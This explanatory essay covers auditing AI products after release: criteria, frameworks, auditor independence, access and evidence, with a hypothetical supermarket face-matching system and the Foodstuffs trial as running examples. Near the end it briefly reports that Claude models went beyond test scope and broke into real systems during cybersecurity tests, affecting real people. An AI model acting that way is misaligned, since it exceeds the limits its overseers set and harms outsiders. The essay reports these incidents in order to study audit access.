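# Auditing AI products and services after release

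## What a post-release audit is and why release changes the task

A post-release audit is a systematic check of whether an AI product already in use meets a stated standard. It ends in a documented verdict. The product may be a face-recognition system in a shop, a speech-to-text service in a clinic or a chatbot that answers a bank's customers. Most of the people who rely on the verdict did not build the product. They may be regulators, buyers, insurers or people the product has wrongly flagged. The post-release period starts when the product enters real use, even if only part of it is running or only some customers have it.

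### Audit, evaluation, monitoring, certification

Auditing is much older than AI. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a shared vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines an audit as a process of gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfils "specified requirements". The object can be a product, service, process or management system. A note to the definition adds that the requirements must exist before the audit starts.

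An audit needs a criterion, which is a measurable condition for passing, with the metric and its limit written down in advance. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and argued from the tool's false positive rates that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with about the same rate of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the dispute to argue that analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data when nobody has specified what counts as fair.

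Evaluation is a broader term than audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. An evaluation can end with a measurement, but in an audit someone must compare that measurement with a limit and declare a result. Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, and it supplies evidence for an audit but no verdict. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use "monitoring" more broadly, for any type of measurement, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST.

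Certification is an independent body's written assurance that something meets specific requirements (ISO, *Conformity assessment* web page). A certificate may well rest on an audit, but a buyer should check what the certifier looked at. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, the arrangements an organisation uses to run its AI work. A firm could in good faith hold a certificate for its AI management system while its face matcher picked out the wrong visitors at a rate nobody had measured.

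### Who audits, and how much they can see

An internal auditor belongs to the firm that makes or runs the product. A hired external auditor comes from outside and works under contract with that firm. An independent third party is free of the firm's control and has no interest in using the product. The hired external auditor is the hardest to classify. ISO/IEC's test is control, so a consultant who acts on a firm's behalf and under its direction is still doing first-party work, meaning the firm is checking itself. A customer who audits a supplier is a second party, because the customer wants to use what the supplier sells.

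Some writers define an audit as independent. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) do so at the start of *Can AI be Auditable?*, but they also discuss internal audits, which roughly matches common usage. They report that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because organisations carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, thinks the value of an internal audit depends on how much power and independence the internal unit has. He prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an evaluation or an assurance exercise.

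Access matters as much as independence. With black-box access, an auditor can only feed in inputs and look at outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Grey-box access falls between them and usually means the running product plus some records and documents, though usage varies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the model's workings and "outside-the-box" for documents, code, training data and deployment details. One of its objections to black-box audits is that the auditor cannot study a component separately from the rest of the system, which is a serious handicap when a product combines parts from several companies.

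### One visitor, three firms

Many AI products involve a supplier, an integrator and a deployer. The supplier makes a recogniser, the component that turns an image, sound or text into a label, match or transcript. The integrator builds a product around it, and the deployer uses the product on real people or cases. One firm can hold two of these roles, and large deployers often do their own integration.

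A hypothetical chain of forty supermarkets wants to know when someone it has banned comes back. It buys an alert system from a security-software firm, the integrator, which rents face matching over the internet from a supplier. A woman who has never been banned from anywhere walks in at four in the afternoon with low sun behind her, and a camera above the door films her. The alert software picks a frame, crops it to her face and sends it to the matcher. The matcher converts the face into a template (a string of numbers), compares it with the templates of everyone on the watchlist and returns the closest entry with a similarity score. If the score is above the threshold, the system reports a match and a guard's phone shows her picture next to the watchlist photograph. The guard compares the two and decides whether to approach her.

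| Part | Who controls it | What can change after release |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Shop chain | Position, lighting, a replacement model |
| Choice of frame and cropping | Integrator | Software updates |
| Watchlist | Shop chain | Its length, the quality of its photographs |
| Matcher | Supplier | A new version that scores faces differently |
| Threshold | Integrator sets a default, shop chain can move it | The setting itself |
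| Alert screen | Integrator | What the guard sees and has to confirm |
| Decision to approach | Shop staff | Training, workload, habit |

The supermarket chain will have to apologise to her, though it controls neither the template nor the score. Its internal audit team is badly placed to find out what went wrong, because it has black-box access to the matcher at best, and perhaps can see only the finished alert. Vadlamani and colleagues list internal teams as the auditors who typically have white-box access, which is fair for a company that trained its own model.

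Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, has a similar arrangement. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes shop cameras feeding a matcher, Imagus, bought from the Australian firm Vix Vizion. Two trained members of staff must verify each match before anyone acts on it. The group's South Island counterpart has a further component, a separate platform called Auror that receives matches from its face-recognition software, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*.

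Foodstuffs North Island describes its threshold as an "accuracy level of 93%", but the figure is a cut-off on the matcher's score, not the share of alerts that turn out to be right. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that the group's 2024 trial in 25 shops produced 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208, or about 69%, were confirmed matches.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents on auditing AI systems as assembled wholes. It warns that integrators may have to answer for failures in technology they have little control over. Its example of this dependence is Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning. The cut-off disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was a Google Form.

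*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and says that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited. For the supermarket, that looks too strong in one respect, because an auditor can count wrong alerts at the door without seeing inside the matcher. But the claim does hold for explaining those alerts or predicting how the next version will behave.

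### Why a good test before release does not settle it

Even if the supplier tested its matcher honestly and the matcher did well, the result describes only one component, on the supplier's pictures, on the day of the test. Much AI testing is similarly narrow. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and colleagues (2025) in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

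Release changes the pictures a face matcher receives. A door camera in low sun produces images unlike those in a test set, and the shop's customers may differ from the people in it. Foodstuffs North Island points to NIST's testing of its matcher, which found it highly accurate on "wild" images, or pictures of people who are not posing. The Privacy Commissioner was more cautious, because the technology came from overseas and lacked training data for New Zealand's population. The Commissioner therefore could not be completely confident that it had dealt with bias, including against Māori and Pacific people. Both statements can be true, since NIST did not run its test in those shops. The watchlist is also an input. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, Sagen cites the Commissioner's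 full report for the finding that Foodstuffs should have checked for low-quality watchlist images before the trial went live. The Commissioner listed that omission among four causes of one serious misidentification.

People also adjust to the product. A banned shoplifter learns to wear a cap. Guards may stop looking hard at alerts after twenty correct ones in a row, or stop looking at all after twenty wrong ones. Vadlamani and colleagues describe how users change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, and how this feedback can amplify the system's biases. The two-person check at Foodstuffs is a sensible defence, but it depends on busy people following it, and no test of the matcher could have predicted how often it would fail. By Sagen's account of the regulator's report, there were up to 13 cases in the trial in which staff approached someone without the full check or found out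 afterwards that they had the wrong person.

The product itself also changes. If the supplier installs a new version of the matcher on its own servers, the scores may shift, and the shop chain's existing threshold would then let through a different set of faces, even if nobody in the shop had changed anything. Deliberate changes also make old evidence out of date. Foodstuffs raised its threshold from 90% to 93% after its evaluator and the regulator recommended an increase, so error figures measured at 90% apply to a product that its shops no longer use.

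Early testing is still useful. Diakopoulos considers it particularly necessary for rare or high-risk situations, and Verma and colleagues warn that auditing a product only after release can let harm spread before the problems are fixed. An audit after release can add evidence of what the product did in actual use, with the cameras, guards and software version in place at the time.

That evidence often lacks its most important part, the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each case, established independently of the system. When the Foodstuffs system finds no match, it deletes the face within 60 seconds, so nobody can later count the banned visitors it missed. When it does find a match, it deletes the image at midnight and keeps an alert record, without the picture, for three years. An auditor who arrives a month later can count the alerts and read what staff decided, but cannot check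 the matches against the faces unless footage from the separate CCTV system survives. Deletion makes the product harder to verify, but it protects the shoppers, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong. The Commissioner found that the trial's privacy safeguards reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable one.

Written notes do not reliably supply the missing information. Sagen reports 104 further cases from the trial with incomplete notes. In 70 of them, the notes left it unclear both whether the person was a match and whether staff had approached them. In another 31, the notes recorded an approach but not whether the person was a match. Sagen adds the 104 cases to the 13 known ones to get 117 potential failures, but the notes don't support that total, because a match with an incomplete note could have been correct or wrong. Even if every match was correct, 104 unresolved cases are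 a problem for an auditor.

### The steps of an audit

For the invented supermarkets, the work would run in roughly this order:

1. Fix the scope (which shops, which software versions, which decisions) and write the audit criterion.
2. Choose the auditor, and agree what the shop chain, the integrator and the supplier will each open up.
3. Collect live cases, establish the ground truth for them and measure the errors.
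4. Test the bought matcher separately, as far as the contracts allow.
5. Decide which later changes would make the result unreliable, and set up monitoring to catch them.
6. Report the verdict with its evidence and limits to someone who can require corrections, then check that the corrections worked.

Methods exist for parts of post-release auditing, but no routine practice combines them into enforceable verdicts that people can compare across products. In the review by Davis and colleagues, 65.5% of the documents conceptualise or propose an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites field scans in which auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, and notes that developers still decide who gets access to their models and in what form.

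## Turning a published framework into a working audit

Suppose the supermarket chain decides to have its alert system audited, and a manager suggests using a recognised framework. Two likely candidates are ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Either would help the chain organise its work, but neither specifies how many wrong alerts an auditor should accept.

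### What the frameworks specify

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as putting AI risk inside a management cycle of policies, responsibilities, processes and continual improvement. A chain that followed the standard would make someone responsible for the alert system, write a policy for its use and review both from time to time. The NIST framework provides a vocabulary and a set of functions, including Map, Measure and Manage, and encourages organisations to document their hazards, performance metrics and controls.

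*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that an organisation could comply fully with the NIST framework and still not know whether its system was safe enough for a hospital or a border post. This criticism is a little unfair, because the paper calls for something like a licence to deploy, which NIST never set out to provide. But an auditor does have to decide whether a system is safe enough for its intended use. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues similarly that a firm can satisfy a governance framework while its AI agent, a system that carries out actions itself, has no meaningful controls at the moment it acts. Some norms, such as logging and data retention limits, are fairly easy to turn into technical controls, but fairness and proportionality need judgement about the particular use.

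The auditor therefore has to add:

- a system boundary, which settles whether the guard's decision is part of what the audit covers
- criteria with limits
- test procedures
- rules on what counts as evidence
- a rule that turns the results into a pass or a fail.

This is a lot of work to leave to the reader of a framework, and it may be one reason so many organisations know the NIST framework but have not really adopted it. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) examines that gap, but it uses language models to simulate the staff around an insurance-underwriting system, so it cannot show how real firms behave.

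### Five reports that complied

A requirement can sound like a criterion and still be met by almost any practice. The clearest evidence comes from forensic science. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined ASB 018, a US standard for validating probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA and quantify the strength of the match. The study checked five public validation reports against the standard's formal requirements, then compared the laboratories' practices with the outcomes the standard was meant to produce.

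All five reports could count as compliant with ASB 018, yet they fell short of the standard's aims at every stage, from setting the scope to communicating the results. Under the standard, laboratories are meant to restrict their use of the software where testing has exposed failures, but the reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to the standard's wording. It leaves important concepts undefined and asks laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, which they can do with little or no testing.

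Courts rely on these documents. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's output because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. In another, the court counted compliance with ASB 018 in favour of admitting the evidence. A laboratory that sets no restrictions gives a judge less to enforce, but it can still claim compliance.

The study covers only five reports, in which laboratories checked software for their own use before starting casework. These checks differ from independent audits of a released product, but a shop chain asked to "consider" the risk of misidentification could comply just as easily.

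### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) tries to remove that room for manoeuvre by proposing the criterion audit, in which an independent external auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other set of norms. The system must satisfy all the criteria, and each criterion must allow the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence. The framework is modelled on financial auditing, so it also requires public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and publication of at least part of the result.

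The auditor can test the system directly or verify tests that the audited firm has already run. Direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. Verification is cheaper for a firm with many systems and a competent internal audit team.

The procedure has five steps. The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system and the organisation around it work. The firm then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. The auditor next checks whether the documents are true, perhaps by reading communication logs or watching staff rerun a calculation. The fourth step is a public report, which states whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The firm may correct factual errors before publication. Finally, the system receives a certificate recording the outcome.

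Lam and colleagues developed a complete audit for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Their 14 criteria cover statistical analysis, governance and risk assessment. The main statistic is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. The sub-criteria require the firm to list every setting that a user can change, give the default values and justify any threshold. The data must span a period within a year of the analysis. The sub-criteria also specify one significance test for samples of 30 or more and another for smaller samples.

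The criteria still require judgement, however. When an impact ratio falls below 0.8, the firm must justify the group's disadvantage and the auditor must assess that justification, so a tool with a ratio of 0.7 does not automatically fail. The paper accepts that auditors will have to make such judgements and calls for training to support them, though it acknowledges that little exists. It also warns of "opinion shopping", in which firms look for the most lenient auditor.

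AI auditing also lacks an agreed set of verdicts. Financial auditors have four types of opinion, each with a defined meaning, including a formal refusal to give an opinion. Lam and colleagues worry that without similar conventions, readers could find even a simple pass or fail hard to interpret.

All the authors worked for BABL AI, a company that had used the framework for bias audits since 2022. They therefore have practical experience that most writers of frameworks lack, and also a commercial interest in audits becoming common, which they disclose. The paper presents the criteria but not the results of those audits, so it doesn't show whether two auditors with the same file would reach the same opinion.

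### A rubric, two pilots and six experts

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) prefer the word "assurance" because they want an outsider to examine how a firm built its system as well as what the system produces, and to help the firm improve.

The assessor first identifies specific people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the original reason for building it to monitoring, and uses a responsibility matrix to decide whom to question most closely about each stage. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documents.

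The next step is to score all this against a "maturity matrix". Its grades run from Lagging through Basic and Intermediate to Industry-Leading, with one grade for the process and another for the outcome. One row concerns how well the system fits the organisation's existing work. A team that never considered how staff do the task today scores Lagging for process, and a system that is worse than the status quo in every relevant respect scores Lagging for outcome. The whole system then gets one of four final grades:

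1. The assessor had inadequate access.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls below baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The first grade is a good idea because a firm that withholds its records gets a published grade that shows it did so. The grades in the middle of the matrix are less clearly defined. An assessor may have to choose between Basic and Intermediate by deciding whether a system "somewhat" or "mostly" fits the business. Three of the experts the researchers consulted thought errors could arise, and inconsistent judgement between assessors was among the possible causes.

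Two members of the research team piloted the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four employees about a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, and seven people, three of them end-users, about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The interviews revealed problems. A leader at the private firm attributed the tagger to the business's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI, and its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". An end-user of the housing tool wanted to know what happened to people after the tool's decisions but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and some knowledge was lost as the teams changed.

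The researchers then gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views. Most found the framework sound and expected it to be usable. One repeatedly called it too high-level. Three wanted changes for firms that buy in their models, such as adding integrators to the list of roles. The supermarket chain would certainly need that addition. A lawyer at a large car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

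The pilots have a serious gap, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they could try out the interviews but had little basis for grading outcomes. On the framework's own scale, an assessor with so little evidence could hardly get past the first grade. Neither system was in routine use. The firm had withdrawn the tagger before it got beyond testing, and the agency was still testing the housing tool. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory, which seems right. It shows that outsiders can learn a good deal by asking, but not that they can reach a verdict on a live product.

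### Missing files and missing limits

Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues had already had problems with evidence in *Pragmatic auditing* (2024). They adapted a standard procedure for auditing information systems, with planning, fieldwork and reporting phases. In the planning phase, the auditor maps the system onto a lifecycle model and picks the relevant questions from a European Commission checklist. The researchers tried the procedure on two systems from organisations in their own consortium.

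The first system gave engineers a ranked list of recommended settings for a safety-relevant machine component, such as an electric actuator that moves a heavy object. The product was close to market, but the auditors could not get the actual data or all the models from its development, because some were no longer accessible. Nobody had logged which recommendations the engineers chose, so the auditors could not tell whether they were just taking the top one. The auditors suggested shuffling the list to find out, and a similar test would work on guards. They also recommended that the firm write down its thresholds for acceptable performance, so that an auditor would have something to compare measurements with.

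The second pilot had the opposite problem. It concerned the vision module of GARMI, a research robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation exercises and stops if it detects pain in the patient's face. The project was so young that its data and model work had not yet produced enough records to audit. Benbouzid and colleagues concluded that auditors need auditability criteria to check before they start planning. For the supermarkets, this could simply mean asking whether the alert images will still exist when the auditor arrives.

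More tools would not necessarily help. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools for AI audits and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. Nearly half of the tools were for identifying or managing standards, and these included statements of principle, checklists and documentation templates. Only 8% of that group contained any code or data. Only two of the 390 tools were for communicating an audit's results.

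Even with so many standards tools to choose from, an auditor at a civil-society organisation asked, "What are we auditing for?" The auditor had seen policies adopt the language of audits without clear metrics or benchmarks. Other interviewees found the available templates too vague or too focused on fairness. Ojewale and colleagues describe the NIST framework's guidance on specific evaluation techniques as fairly broad. They also cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners in which only 7% used a standardised framework for their overall audit protocol. The interviewees all worked in North America or Europe, and the catalogue stops in September 2023, so the picture may have changed since.

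Later testimony suggests that it has not changed much. For their NIST report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring:

| Category | Question it answers | Example from the shops |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrong alerts become more common |
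| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Alerts arrive after the visitor has left |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | Guards stop checking the pictures |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | An outsider alters the watchlist |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Images stay on file too long |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects? | People avoid the only shop nearby |

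Participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against. One remarked that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another did not know what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. Others asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and called for thresholds that would trigger a review when a system deviated from it. Participants also lacked good ground-truth data.

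These are anonymous remarks from workshop notes, and Rao and colleagues do not estimate how many organisations have each problem. The report also focuses mainly on generative AI. Even so, two years after NIST published its risk framework, practitioners were telling it that they still did not know what to measure.

### Faults between the parts

An auditor who knows what to measure can still measure too little of the system. The scoping review by Davis and colleagues concerns audits that cover more than the model. They searched six academic databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, which gave them 4,259 to screen. After removing duplicates, reviewers read titles and abstracts and voted to keep 58 documents, most of them the proposals already mentioned.

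Those 58 documents have little in common. Between them they assess 33 qualities, with an average of seven each and a maximum of 18. They contain more than 28 distinct approaches, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Only about a third produce a pass, a fail or a similar category. By the definition used here, many of the others are closer to evaluations, and Davis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

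The review identifies three integration sites, or places where parts meet and faults can arise:

- *Inter-component* integration joins parts of a single AI system. In the supermarket, the integrator's software crops a face and sends it to the matcher. An update that crops more tightly could change the scores even though both programs passed their own tests.
- *System-environment* integration joins the whole system to the place and people around it, such as the low sun at the door or a guard with a queue to deal with.
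- *Multi-system* integration joins two or more AI systems. The review's example is a commercial language model that summarises patient records for a second system, which predicts clinical risk from the summaries. A shop might have a chatbot write incident reports from its alerts, and a doubtful match could then turn into a confident paragraph in somebody's file.

An audit of the matcher alone misses faults at all three sites, because it either leaves out the other parts or replaces them with a clean test set. Some researchers overlook the difference between auditing a model and auditing the whole system. Davis and colleagues point to an audit of melanoma-detection systems that used only model-level measures, such as sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model catches. A dermatologist who overrules the model, or a clinic with a poor camera, would not affect the sensitivity measured by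 such an audit.

The review found three qualities specific to integration, and all are rare. Compatibility (whether connected parts work together) appears in 10.3% of the documents, completeness (whether a process has all the pieces it needs) in 8.6%, and oversight (who has the authority to decide) in 6.9%. Multi-system faults get the least attention. The documents usually split these risks between the model provider and the downstream deployment, and rarely have the two sides trace a fault together.

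The review appeared in August 2026, but its search is two years old and misses later work. It covers academic databases and documents in English and excludes ISO and IEEE standards. Consultants who audit clients in confidence do not usually publish the results in journals, so the review describes the research literature better than commercial practice. It supports the claim that researchers propose audits far more often than they publish examples of established ones. The number and quality of private audits remain unknown.

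### Writing a criterion for the shops

Suppose the chain's policy requires that "the system shall be accurate and fair". Generic principles like this are hard for organisations and auditors to put into practice, a problem Verma and colleagues also criticise in AI regulation. The table turns the requirement into something an auditor could test. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the criterion | Text for the supermarkets |
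|---|---|
| Boundary | Everything from the door camera to the guard's decision to approach, in all forty shops, with the software versions, watchlist rules and threshold recorded on the first day |
| Error | An alert that pairs a visitor with a photograph of someone else |
| Limit on wrong alerts | At most 10 per 100,000 visits |
| Limit on wrong approaches | Guards approach the visitor in at most 1 in 20 wrong alerts |
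| Limit on misses | The system raises an alert for at least 80 of 100 volunteers whom the chain has put on the watchlist |
| Fairness limit | No listed group of visitors has a rate of wrong alerts more than 1.5 times the overall rate |
| Test procedure | Four weeks of normal trading, with two outside reviewers comparing the pictures in every alert without seeing the score |
| Evidence rule | An alert with a missing picture or an incomplete note counts as wrong |
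| Decision | Pass if every limit holds after allowing for sampling error, fail if any measured result breaks its limit, otherwise inconclusive |

Writing the decision rule before the test can change the result. Suppose the shops have a million visits in the four weeks and the reviewers find 90 wrong alerts, or 9 per 100,000 visits, which is just inside the limit. If wrong alerts occur independently, the 95% confidence interval extends past the limit, to about 11. A chain that wrote its rule afterwards would call this a pass, but under the rule in the table it is inconclusive and the test has to run for longer.

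The evidence rule is deliberately harsh. In the Foodstuffs trial, incomplete notes left 104 cases unresolved. Counting poor notes against the chain gives its managers a reason to get them finished. The chain would also have to keep the pictures long enough for the reviewers to see them. If its system deleted them at midnight, as the Foodstuffs system does, the reviewers could come in every evening.

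Fairness is the hardest line to test. As the COMPAS dispute showed, the criterion has to specify one definition of fairness. The chain also has no record of its shoppers' ethnicity, so somebody would have to estimate it. One approach comes from the hiring criteria of Lam and colleagues, which require a firm that infers people's demographic groups to disclose and justify its method and to carry the resulting error through to the final ratios.

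The chain should not choose the limits alone. Benbouzid and colleagues observe that current audits depend heavily on the audited organisation's specifications, which can hide blind spots. *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of just validating the company's choices. The criteria can still be fixed in advance, provided the auditor writes them down before seeing any results.

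### Must frameworks stay general?

A framework can reasonably leave out limits, because uses differ too much for one set to fit them all. A limit on wrong alerts per 100,000 visits is meaningless for speech-to-text in a clinic. Rao and colleagues list monitoring's dependence on the particular use among its main barriers, and one workshop participant blamed inconsistent metrics for the difficulty of building shared monitoring tools. Benbouzid and colleagues concluded from their pilots that no single procedure fits every system. Lam and colleagues warn that very restrictive rules can reduce an audit to ticking boxes, while very broad ones let too much through.

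This is a good reason to leave the number out of a general framework, but a much weaker reason to let an organisation go without a number. A framework could require every audit to state its boundary, metric, limit and decision rule before testing begins, and let people who know how the system is used set the values. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends something similar, a standard process in which auditors choose the specific methods. Jin and colleagues want standards to specify who is responsible for what, the minimum activities and the essential steps in between.

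The DNA standard, ASB 018, is vague even though it covers one kind of software, used for one purpose in one kind of laboratory. This also counts against the idea that standards are vague because they have to cover a variety of software and uses. Jin and colleagues caution that fitting a standard to its users' current habits can undermine it. They want people other than the intended users to help write standards, to counterbalance the users' wish for flexibility.

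When limits are set locally, verdicts are no longer comparable. If one chain passes at 10 wrong alerts per 100,000 visits and another at 50, a shopper or an insurer learns very little from the word "passed". Shared criteria for face recognition in shops, with a common metric and perhaps a common limit, would fix this. But the retailers and software firms with the most relevant knowledge for writing them would also be bound by them. Lam and colleagues consider the fear of corporate capture warranted, and point to financial reporting, where an independent board maintains the standards.

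## Choosing an auditor and getting access

Once the supermarket chain has written its criterion, it needs someone to apply it. Its own audit team could start immediately, since it can already open the watchlist and question the guards, but it would be judging a system that its managers chose. An outside auditor has less reason to be lenient but has to ask for almost everything it needs, and the firm under audit often decides what to provide.

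### What each auditor can see

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) is the most detailed survey of AI auditors, though it is now four years old. It contacted 189 organisations and received 152 replies, 56 of them from people who had personally taken part in an AI audit. None of the 11 internal auditors reported lacking necessary access to data or to the technical side of the system, but 58% of the 12 contractors and 50% of the 16 independent auditors did. The percentages are rough because the groups were tiny and most respondents were in the US, but the gap between internal auditors and the other two groups is large.

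Good access is of little use to an internal audit team if the firm doesn't want to know what the team might find. One head of internal audit said that companies avoid investigating their data because they would then have to fix what they found. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute said that company lawyers blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". Internal critics can also lose their jobs. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.

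A company that commissions an audit can limit its scope before the work begins. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. HireVue then made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, gave its auditors much more access, letting them examine its code and run tests on deliberately biased data. But Pymetrics also paid for the study and helped frame its questions, and several of its employees were co-authors.

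Government bodies have no client to please, and some have legal powers to demand records, but they are often short of staff and expertise. Raji and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when assessing medical AI. A government tester that depends on a company's goodwill for access also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

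The UK AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access on, and published the result even though it was awkward. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Deep access is therefore risky, because an auditor who removes a safeguard has to contain the behaviour it prevented.

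Academic researchers and journalists usually work without a contract and can publish what they find. They have their own biases, since a striking failure makes a better article than a pass, and an academic may need the same company's data for the next project. Users see only their own cases, but they can notice problems the developer missed, as Twitter's users did when they spotted bias in its image-cropping software. Twitter later released the code and offered prizes to anyone who could demonstrate harm.

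### Who chooses and pays

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from older kinds of audit, which Raji and colleagues review. In a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firm they inspected. The trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so the change in payment may not explain all of the improvement. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to pick lenient ones, so inspectors compete by being lenient.

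Familiarity has a similar effect. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Selling other services also makes auditors more lenient. Emissions-testing stations with more to sell to a car's owner were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits. This should worry anyone who plans to hire a consultancy that also installs AI systems.

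Replacing the auditor every few years is a less certain remedy. A new auditor may notice things the last one had stopped seeing, but needs time to learn how the firm's data fit together. For an alert system with parts from three companies, learning this could take up much of a short audit.

None of these studies is about AI, and a smoke reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about fairness, but the incentives probably carry over. The supermarket chain could ask its insurer or the privacy regulator to pick the auditor, pay a fixed fee before testing starts, and agree to buy nothing else from the same firm. Several retailers could go further by paying into a shared fund. Raji and colleagues favour an oversight board that would set rules on independence and discipline auditors who broke them.

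### What each kind of evidence can support

A request for "full access" is easy for a firm to refuse, so it is better for an auditor to start with a claim and ask for the evidence that would test it.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | How this version of the matcher responds to pictures the auditor chose | How often such pictures occur in the shops, and why the matcher fails on them |
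| Decision logs | How many alerts there were and what staff did about them | Banned visitors the system missed, and whether each match was right |
| Version records | Which software and threshold produced an alert | Whether a newer version makes fewer errors |
| Complaints | That a failure happened, and where to look for more | The error rate, because many people never complain |
| Training-data documents | Whether the supplier had few pictures of some groups | How accurately the finished matcher handles those groups |
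| Model internals | Why the matcher fails, and weaknesses that ordinary tests miss | What a guard does with the alert |
| Staff interviews | How people use the system on a busy day | Whether their account is accurate |

The row on training data is strict because developers can train many different models from the same data, and these can differ in accuracy and fairness, as Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. So can models that share a training procedure, or an architecture but not its learned weights. Such records are still useful for finding bad decisions. Around 2017, one formula that Facebook used to rank posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", and so amplified emotional content. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked the company to justify that weighting, but would have needed the running system to measure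 its effect.

Logs can also be incomplete without their owner noticing, and an outsider's request for records can expose the gap before the outsider has read any of them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that were meant to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

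Complaints are easy to collect but neglected. In the 2022 survey, 42% of auditors lacked the access they needed to reports of harm after deployment. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted their next inspection results. They also cite evidence that residents of poorer neighbourhoods report fewer problems to their city, so a low number of complaints from one location does not necessarily mean the product is accurate there.

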